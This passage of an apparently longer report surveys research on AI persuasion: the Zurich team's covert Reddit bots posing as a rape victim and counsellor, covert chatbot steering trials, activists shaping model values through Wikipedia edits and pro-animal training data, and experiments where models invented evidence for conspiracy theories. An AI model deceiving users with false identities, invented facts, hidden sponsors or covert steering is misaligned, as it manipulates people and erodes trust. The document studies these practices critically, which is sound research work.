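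### Invented identities and the moderators' complaint

The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. Their announcement, copied in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists some of the people the AI had pretended to be: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI comments and describes another persona, a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

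Besides raising ethical problems, these identities affect what the experiment can show about persuasion. A reader can examine an argument about teachers' pay, but has to take a stranger's account of abuse on trust. If the stranger doesn't exist, the comment is manipulation, and a delta earned that way is poor evidence that the AI argued well. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the team's instructions to the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy.

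The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators say they would have refused permission if the team had asked. They complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated people without consent and had compiled personal details about them. They also objected that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission. They asked the university to advise against publication, review its approval process, apologise publicly and require moderators' permission for such studies in future.

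The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method avoids the ethical problem, but it can't show how people respond when they mistake an AI for a person, which the Zurich team wanted to learn.

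According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the university's ethics committee had warned the team in advance that the study was "exceptionally" challenging, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value.

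Outside critics disagreed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory on online communities at Cornell, asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The university considered risks to individual users, such as trauma, while Gilbert and the moderators were also concerned about harm to the forum as a whole, which depends on users believing that they are talking to humans.

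Reddit threatened legal action, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said they did so "of their own accord", in a statement quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Without a full paper, outsiders can't easily check how many of the roughly 70 deltas in the analysis went to comments that relied on a made-up personal background.

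### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Most people who open a chatbot want help with something, and few are looking for someone to challenge their politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change their views anyway. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so.
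- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The open group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

In an invented example, a café owner who supports a higher minimum wage asks for help with next year's budget. The covert chatbot calculates the budget and mentions in passing that some cafés cut staff when wages rise. If the owner only asks for cake recipes, the chatbot has no opportunity to bring up the minimum wage.

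Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, those effects would be 0.7 and 7.2 points. On a policy question with two possible answers, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation shifted views, so the covert result was not due to unusually stubborn participants or an issue on which nobody changes their mind. The shift was also close in size to the one Chen, Kalla and Le found in their survey experiment on college tuition.

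If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would then be roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The covert effect could therefore be zero, or two or three times the estimate, but the study would probably have detected an effect half as large as that of the open conversation.

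### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The covert figure is an average over everyone in the group, including those who never mentioned the policy. It combines two quantities:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached.

The average effect of 0.034 could reflect a strong influence on a few people or a weak influence on many. If the covert arguments moved everyone who encountered them as much as the open conversation did, they reached only about 9% of the group (0.034/0.36). If they reached half the group, the effect on those people averaged 0.068.

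Both factors probably contributed. Everyday requests rarely involve an economic policy. When they do, the chatbot still has to answer the user's question, which leaves less room for argument than a conversation devoted to the policy. The covert chatbot's effects also had up to eight weeks to fade, while people in the open group had their persuasive conversation at the end. A demand effect may have inflated the figure for the open group.

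Disclosing the aim to persuade is unlikely to have made the conversation more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change how much their belief in the theories fell. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this aim made a chatbot less persuasive about British policies. If anything, hiding its aim should have made the covert chatbot more persuasive.

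It spent too little time on the subject. In *Just the Facts*, the AI became much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument, and a passing remark has little room for either. Covert persuasion can do better when people have to stay on the topic, as in the Hong Kong study, where a chatbot with a hidden rule discussed each immoral act for five minutes.

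### Does exposure limit mass persuasion?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because a persuader first has to get someone to listen, and existing views are hard to shift. Hackenburg's team, whose AI beat the champion debaters, cites a paper with the same argument in its title, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

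*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates receiving a message from accepting it, which can only happen afterward. Arguing better only makes people more likely to accept the message, and the share who receive it can be very small. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters, or 17 in every 1,000, answered a chatbot's text messages. Even if the chatbot had been as effective as Kalla's open conversation, it would have won over three or four of those 17. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives an even lower figure, with 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

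Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that research on AI persuasion usually requires participants to see the AI's messages, so it doesn't address whether people consider AI outreach legitimate.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that a chatbot would persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the expense must come from getting voters into the conversation.

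Tadepalli claims that AI persuasion has not appeared in the real world and cites the midterms as evidence. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, which cost at least $187 million, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and an advertisement is not a conversation. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. But investigators can only count the operations they catch. The Zurich researchers say that in four months nobody on r/changemyview raised the suspicion that AI had written their comments, so a successful operation could also go unnoticed.

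Those more worried about public opinion point to the number of conversations and people's growing reliance on chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as which facts an answer includes and what it assumes, can compound into a significant influence that users may not notice. Huxiu's commentary adds that if people come to rely on AI to search, shop and find political information, even a small effect per conversation would give its owners great power. It also notes that people have often exaggerated the effects of new media. In comments published by AIhub, the psychologist David Rand said he expects chatbots to become increasingly important in political campaigns.

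The two sides are partly thinking of different persuaders. A campaign has to find its audience, while the company behind a popular chatbot already has one. Kalla's trial is closer to the company's position because the participants were using the chatbot anyway. Eight weeks of nudging still moved them by only about a point, which counts against the idea that persuasion compounds rapidly, at least on this policy. Evidently, people can use a chatbot without spending much time on the subject its owner cares about.

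A small effect could still matter if a company applied it to everyone. One percentage point is 10,000 people in every million, enough to decide a close referendum. The trial was too small, though, to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect. The effect could also grow if more people ask chatbots about news and politics, because the subject would come up more often.

Persuaders can also get around the problem of exposure by going where people are already arguing. The Zurich accounts did not have to wait for a subject to come up, because posters had stated their opinions and asked for replies. But this approach reaches only people who seek out disagreement. In four months, the accounts found 1,061 suitable posts and earned about 70 deltas in the discussions that remained.

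### Recipes and shopping lists

A chatbot might have more opportunities to covertly persuade people about diet than about economic policy. People eat several times a day, and they ask chatbots for recipes, shopping lists, restaurant suggestions and advice on losing weight. Over eight weeks, a chatbot could reach a far higher share of its users on diet than on a policy that comes up only occasionally.

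How much that would help depends on why Kalla's covert effect was so small. If the policy came up for only 9% of the covert group, and those people shifted their views as much as people in the open conversation did, a subject that came up for everyone would produce an average effect of about 0.36. If the arguments instead reached half the group but barely changed those people's views, reaching everyone would raise the average only to about 0.07. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on food.

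A request for a recipe is also a poor opening for a moral argument, because someone who asks how long to roast a chicken has not asked whether chickens matter morally. If a chatbot brought up slaughter every time, users would soon notice that it was trying to persuade them, and they might resist, as people often do when pressed to eat less meat.

The chatbot could instead influence what people choose without trying to change their opinions, for instance by listing the lentil dishes first. Experiments on other purchases suggest that such steering can be powerful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue using a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly designated a fifth of the products as sponsored. When the chatbots tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored products nearly three times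 as often.

In another experiment, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on financial and emotional decisions, including which weight-loss medication to choose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, the shift reached 38 percentage points. Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

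These effects are much larger than Kalla's, but the people in both experiments had come for a recommendation and had no strong reason to prefer one option over another. Someone choosing dinner knows what they like and may have a family to feed, and if they want beef, they can ignore a suggestion of lentils or ask again. Such steering could change what some people eat without changing their views of animals, and they might return to their old meals once the suggestions stopped.

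## Efforts to change what models say about animals

A chatbot can take a position on animals without arguing for one. In one query from *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a dog owner whose neighbours are complaining asks whether citrus-spray bark collars are all much the same. A chatbot that only compares prices treats the dog's discomfort as irrelevant, while one that asks why the dog is barking takes it into account. Chatbots face the same choice when users ask about roasting a chicken, building a coop or subsidising farms.

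It can be hard to tell a moral stance from ordinary caution. In Faunalytics' *AI Model Selection*, two researchers who study vegan pet food asked eight AI tools about vegan diets for dogs. Seven recommended consulting a vet and monitoring the dog's health. The researchers suspected a mild bias but conceded they had not asked specifically about nutritionally sound diets. A fairer test would check whether the tools give the same advice about switching to a new meat-based food.

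Developers' training shapes what models say about animals, and outsiders can try to influence those answers by writing text that models will learn from. Much of the research on animals and AI comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants models to give animals more weight. Jasmine Brazilek of CaML co-wrote the next two studies and most of the 2026 benchmarks described below.

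### 125 edits to Wikipedia

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examined the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about companies, politicians and similar subjects. The group, which includes Gnauck, had made 125 edits to 115 pages. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia and often give it extra weight.

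The most direct test would be to train a large model with and without the edits, which would be extremely expensive. The team instead ran three tests on small Llama models:

1. They paired 36 edited sections with other sections of the same articles. They then ranked the texts by how closely the adjustment each would cause in Llama 3.1 8B matched the adjustment that would help it predict a given question. For 80 questions about animal welfare, edited sections took 68% of the top five places, where chance would give 50%. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they took 52%.
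2. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and estimated how much leaving out each text would worsen its predictions. In all five repetitions, the ten most influential texts for the animal welfare questions were edits. For the other questions, four to six of the ten were.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the edits and another on the random passages, and compared how well each predicted the edited text.

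The third test used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The copy trained on the edits scored 8.4 on the edited text, 32% lower than the other copy's 12.4. The original model scored 11.9.

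These tests don't show that the edits changed the model's values. Brazilek and colleagues call the text in the third test "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it, but their methods describe only the training texts. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorisation. The random passages were not about animals, so any writing on animal welfare might have had the same influence. Most importantly, the team measured prediction, not the model's responses in conversation. A supermarket's defence of its record on hens might also help a model predict a question about that supermarket's hens.

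The team argues that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest models, because developers repeat Wikipedia text in training and news reports contain the same facts. But the edits made up half of the texts in the second test. If each edited section had 300 tokens and counted nine times, through repetition and extra weight, in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the edits would account for about one token in 47 million. News reports of the same facts would strengthen the message but leave less for the edits to add.

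### Assertive and hedged writing

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested whether advocacy writing changes a model's stance. They prepared 1,000 pairs of short passages, each pair differing in one of ten features. For example, one passage describes a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and its partner describes a protocol for doing so. For each feature, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 passages with the feature and another on their 100 partners without it, and repeated this five times.

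They then gave each copy 50 questions with two prepared answers. One reached a pro-animal conclusion, while the other acknowledged the concern but concluded differently. The two answers shared most of their vocabulary about animals, so a model could not prefer one merely because it had learned the words. The score was

preference = average log p (pro-animal answer) − average log p (other answer),

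where each average is taken over the answer's tokens. Zero means no preference. The original Llama scored 0.774, which means that it gave the tokens of the pro-animal answers about 2.2 times the probability of those in the alternatives.

| Feature of the training text | Llama score with it | Llama score without it | Difference | Difference for Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain rather than tentative claims | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 | +0.013 (could be chance) |
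| Moral vocabulary | 0.891 | 0.717 | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 | +0.043 (could be chance) |
| Praise or criticism | 0.863 | 0.699 | +0.164 | +0.039 (could be chance) |
| Severe harm | 0.829 | 0.726 | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedges such as "possibly" | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Storytelling and events set in the present also raised the score, and writing in the first person made no clear difference.

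Before training, the model already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Training on confident claims lowered its score from 0.774 to 0.688, and training on tentative ones lowered it to 0.496. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that confident text strengthens pro-animal reasoning and tentative text weakens it, but the confident text only preserved more of the model's existing preference. Of the features that produced a higher score than their paired alternatives, only moral vocabulary, praise or criticism, and severe harm raised it above the original model's.

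Their advice to writers is to assert a position instead of describing a scene. That distinction explains the result for moral vocabulary better than the one for certainty. In their example of a confident passage, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped, which is not a moral position. The effect of certainty also nearly vanished in Mistral 7B, a model about seven times larger.

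Text that influences a model may also be poorly suited to human readers. Appeals to animal welfare can put off readers who are attached to meat, and under Wikipedia's neutrality rule, editors could not call a farming practice cruel in the encyclopedia's own voice.

### What current models do about animals

Benchmarks (standard tests run on many models) show mixed results. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that the researchers considered speciesist, meaning that they discriminate against animals because of their species. One expressed delight in a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat. Someone who thinks wearing leather is acceptable would not count the low rates of condemnation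 as errors.

The same team also compared seven models with people. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, the models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.3, while American adults averaged about 3.6. But when choosing between rescuing one person and up to 100 dogs or pigs, the models favoured the person even more strongly than adults did.

Luong and colleagues tested whether seven newer models would maintain a position under pressure. Each of about 1,088 conversations began with an everyday request, followed by a direct question about animal welfare and three objections, such as the claim that higher standards would ruin farmers. Another model scored how well the first model maintained its stance, from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76, GPT-5.5 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.31. Scores were highest for pets (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52),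 farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40).

These scores are not very reliable. Three experts who rated 40 of the conversations hardly agreed with one another (their average correlation was 0.21), and the automatic scores averaged 0.27 higher than theirs. A high score also isn't always desirable, since a model should sometimes give way to a good objection.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for users in 13 scenarios. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19%. The researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so a low score partly reflects giving customers what they asked for. When the instructions described the travel company as caring about animals, scores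 rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

In Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues' *HarvestBench* (2026), models drove simulated tractors and could swerve around animals, usually by using a little extra fuel. When the instructions said that the crew would be scored partly on its morality, five of six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six drove over more than 84%. Adding four sentences about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%, even with the line about morality still in place. A company that writes a model's instructions can apparently change how the model treats animals far more easily than a Wikipedia editor can.

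### Training for compassion, and developers' rules

More training can also shift a model's stance, though the shift may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 AI-written documents that presented concern for animals as normal and beneficial. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a copy trained on pro-animal questions and answers. The documents supplied about 27 times as much relevant text, so their format may not explain the gap. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two copies scored 52.2% and 51.7%. CaML developed the test alongside the training method, and had not checked its AI judge's scores against human experts' judgments.

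Some developers worry that training models to give weight to animal suffering would produce "ardent vegans", according to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a CaML article about its public ranking of models. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained this way still answered coding and science questions normally. This is some evidence that the training doesn't cause irrelevant lectures, but it doesn't show whether answers about food would be slanted.

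Anthropic publishes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which by its own account plays a crucial role in training. A passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to be even-handed, to engage respectfully with many perspectives and to lean towards balanced information on political questions. The CaML article reports that the constitution also tells Claude not to harm animals. CaML credits this instruction for the difference between Claude Opus 4.6, which came first in its ranking, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which came last. The two models may differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone cannot establish the cause.

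Claude should present several views on political questions, but this aim can conflict with concern for animal welfare. Whether to ban cages for hens is a political question, for example, but the cages also harm the hens. Anthropic does not intend Claude's constitution to work as a rigid legal document, so it leaves Claude to do much of the weighing between these aims.

### Writing assistants with a slant

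A model's stance can also affect users who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what these people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

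Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views moved towards the assistant's by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they did not accept its suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). That would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

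Most participants did not notice the bias in the AI's suggestions. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says that warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift in their opinions. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people who write out a view partly persuade themselves.

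For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions replaced much of the work of finding ideas and words. The writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

These shifts are far larger than the effect found in the eight-week covert chatbot trial, probably because the writers had to spend the whole task on the subject. None of the reported topics concerned animals, and the researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided. Someone drafting a school essay on factory farming with an ordinary assistant would probably be influenced less, and the direction would depend on the model and its instructions.

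### Whose view should be the default?

Advocates accused of meddling reply that the models were never neutral to begin with. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* argues that models inherit human prejudices from their training text, much of which treats using animals as normal. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest the same cause but call it speculation. In their study, four models mostly refused to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but 59% of the models' continuations about pigs, cows and chickens were neutral or approving.

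People disagree about that difference because of the standard they apply as much as the evidence. Someone who thinks a pig's suffering matters as much as a dog's sees it as a prejudice. Someone who thinks a model should reflect common opinion may see nothing to correct, or may object that models score as less speciesist than the public.

A critic can also accept that the default is slanted and still object to a few activists changing it, because the existing text at least comes from millions of writers and users cannot tell who has adjusted the answers. Wikipedia edits are easier to defend, because they cite sources and anyone can see, challenge or reverse them. CaML's training documents are harder to defend, because their template credited claims about the benefits of compassion to institutions drawn at random from a list. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that the technique could instil bad values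 as well as good ones, and call for training data to be audited and such interventions to be disclosed.

The meat industry could use all of these methods too. Brazilek and colleagues point out that companies already edit Wikipedia to protect their reputations. A producer could add accurate, sourced material on jobs, nutrition or improvements in housing, and could pay people to keep doing it. If models learn mainly from how often and how firmly a view is stated, whoever can publish the most would have the advantage, regardless of how good their reasons are.

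## False claims, manipulation and attempts to limit them

An argument against factory farming can change someone's mind through rational persuasion or manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as rational when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and as manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making.

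They also distinguish harm in how someone is persuaded (process harm) from harm that follows from it (outcome harm). On many accounts, manipulation always does some process harm because it bypasses a person's judgement, though other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh that harm. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. In one of their examples, a person develops an eating disorder after an AI gives them good reasons to eat more healthily.

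People disagree less about process harms, such as lying, than about many outcome harms, and this matters most on moral questions. If a chatbot lies to persuade someone to give up pork, an animal advocate will probably call the outcome good and a pig farmer will probably call it bad, but both can agree that the chatbot should not have lied.

### One argument made four ways

Suppose a chatbot argues against farrowing crates for sows. It could make its case in four ways:

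| Version | What the user hears | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | A sow in a crate cannot turn around. Farmers use crates to reduce piglet deaths, but campaigners say deaths can be as low in well-managed pens. | Rational persuasion |
| Selected facts | A sow in a crate cannot turn around. The chatbot never mentions piglets. | Depends on what the user expects |
| Invented facts | A veterinary study, which does not exist, found that most crated sows die within a year. | Manipulation by deception |
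| Hidden sponsor | The chatbot gives the true facts but calls itself a neutral farming guide, although a maker of plant-based meat pays for it. | Deception about the speaker |

Cherry-picking is the hardest case to judge. El-Sayed and colleagues include it among the techniques that can make AI persuasion harmful, but every advocate leaves something out, and readers of a campaign leaflet expect that. The omission does more harm when the user believes the chatbot is an impartial adviser and when the missing fact would change a reasonable person's conclusion.

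The invented study might be defensible under the framework if it spared many pigs from suffering, since a good enough outcome can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. But the user would have agreed to something because of a study that does not exist, and anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the chatbot's true claims too.

The facts are just as true when the sponsor is hidden, but the user has one less reason to ask what the chatbot left out, and the sponsor profits if the user doesn't ask. A pork producer could use the same four methods to defend crates.

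Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames a client about their body. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories show how well invented facts can persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models were allowed to lie in all four experiments except the third. None of the results concerns meat or animals.

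| Experiment | Model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The study had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change after chats on unrelated subjects. The gap of about 25 points between the two directions in each of the first two experiments can be measured without a control group, although a demand effect could have widened it. All participants began undecided, so the results do not show that a model could convert a firm sceptic.

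In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them. Arguing for the truth was more effective only in producing the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, about 27% of the relevant factual claims GPT-4o made in favour of the theories were false. They still rated its arguments stronger than those against the theories, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so the misleading model agreed with them more than the honest one did.

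Willingness to support the theory publicly followed a different pattern. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. However, participants did not actually publish the posts.

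### True facts can also mislead

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its persuasive effect fell by about 60%. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions to promote the theory. In 14.8% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory, and in some it ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in this group. The average for the remaining conversations must then have been about

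(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points.

By this calculation, the accuracy rule's effect came somewhat more from weaker arguments, which account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8 points, than from the model refusing or changing sides, which accounts for the drop from 7.8 to 4.6.

A rise of 7.8 points is still considerable for a model that mostly told the truth. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A model can mislead without lying if it emphasises suspicious details, omits their context or arranges true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion. Fact-checkers who test one claim at a time will find little wrong with such an argument, and they would also pass the chatbot that never mentions piglets.

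In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but when told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to comply in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other developers had not done so.

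### Corrections

After the first experiment, a second chatbot told people that the first one had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theories the first chatbot had promoted fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came straight after the lie, addressed each false claim, and reached everyone who had been misinformed. A campaign that invents a study about sows won't send its audience a rebuttal, and its opponents may not know who read the original message. Readers might also have told friends about the study or changed what they buy before a correction arrived.

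### Accuracy in election campaigns

Chatbots also make false claims without being asked to. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans took part in the experiment on the 2024 presidential election, and that the chatbots were told to stick to facts. A three-round conversation moved support 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

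Most claims were accurate, but claims supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those supporting Kamala Harris on a 0 to 100 accuracy scale. The gap narrowed during the conversation, and the regression results in the supplement imply that it fell from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the last. Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and every model's claims were less accurate when supporting Trump than when supporting Harris.

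The gaps in accuracy were smaller elsewhere. In the standard version of the Canadian experiment, claims for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre scored about 3 points lower than those for the Liberal Mark Carney. In Poland, claims for the right-wing candidate Karol Nawrocki scored about 6 points lower than those for Rafał Trzaskowski. Chatbots arguing about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts were about equally accurate on both sides. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". But each country's experiment had only one right-leaning candidate, so the gaps may have as much to do with the particular politicians as with the political right.

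An AI system did the fact-checking, so one could object that it was biased too. Its ratings of 207 articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62. A crowd of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also agreed, on average, with its verdict on each of 80 statements from the American experiment.

Models might have a similar imbalance on meat, for instance if their training data includes more about the nutritional value of beef than about the welfare of fish. These experiments don't test that, and telling a model to be factual might not remove the imbalance.

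### Why value questions escape a test of truth

Requiring models to be accurate weakened their case for conspiracy theories partly because nearly all the theories were false. An automated fact-check rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so a model had few accurate claims to support them with. But a fact-check cannot settle whether it is wrong to keep a sow in a crate, even if, as some philosophers think, such moral questions have right answers.

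Both sides of a moral dispute, such as one over diet or animal welfare, can make true claims. Requiring language models to be accurate would stop them from inventing evidence for either side, but it would not favour the better conclusion, although it did with conspiracy theories.

Fact-checking becomes unreliable when a statement mixes facts with values. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al.), an anonymous referee asked whether the claim that Trump had managed the COVID response effectively was a factual claim or a subjective argument to which fact-checking does not apply.

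The examples in the supplement support the referee's objection. The AI fact-checker gave 80 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's courage after an attack. It found that the events matched its sources but noted that not everyone would agree with the interpretation. It gave 90 to a passage on Harris's health policy, listing only phrasing and emotional appeals as faults. It might likewise mark down a chatbot's claims about pigs for using the word "cruel", as though that were a factual error.

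### Is persuasion by evidence welcome?

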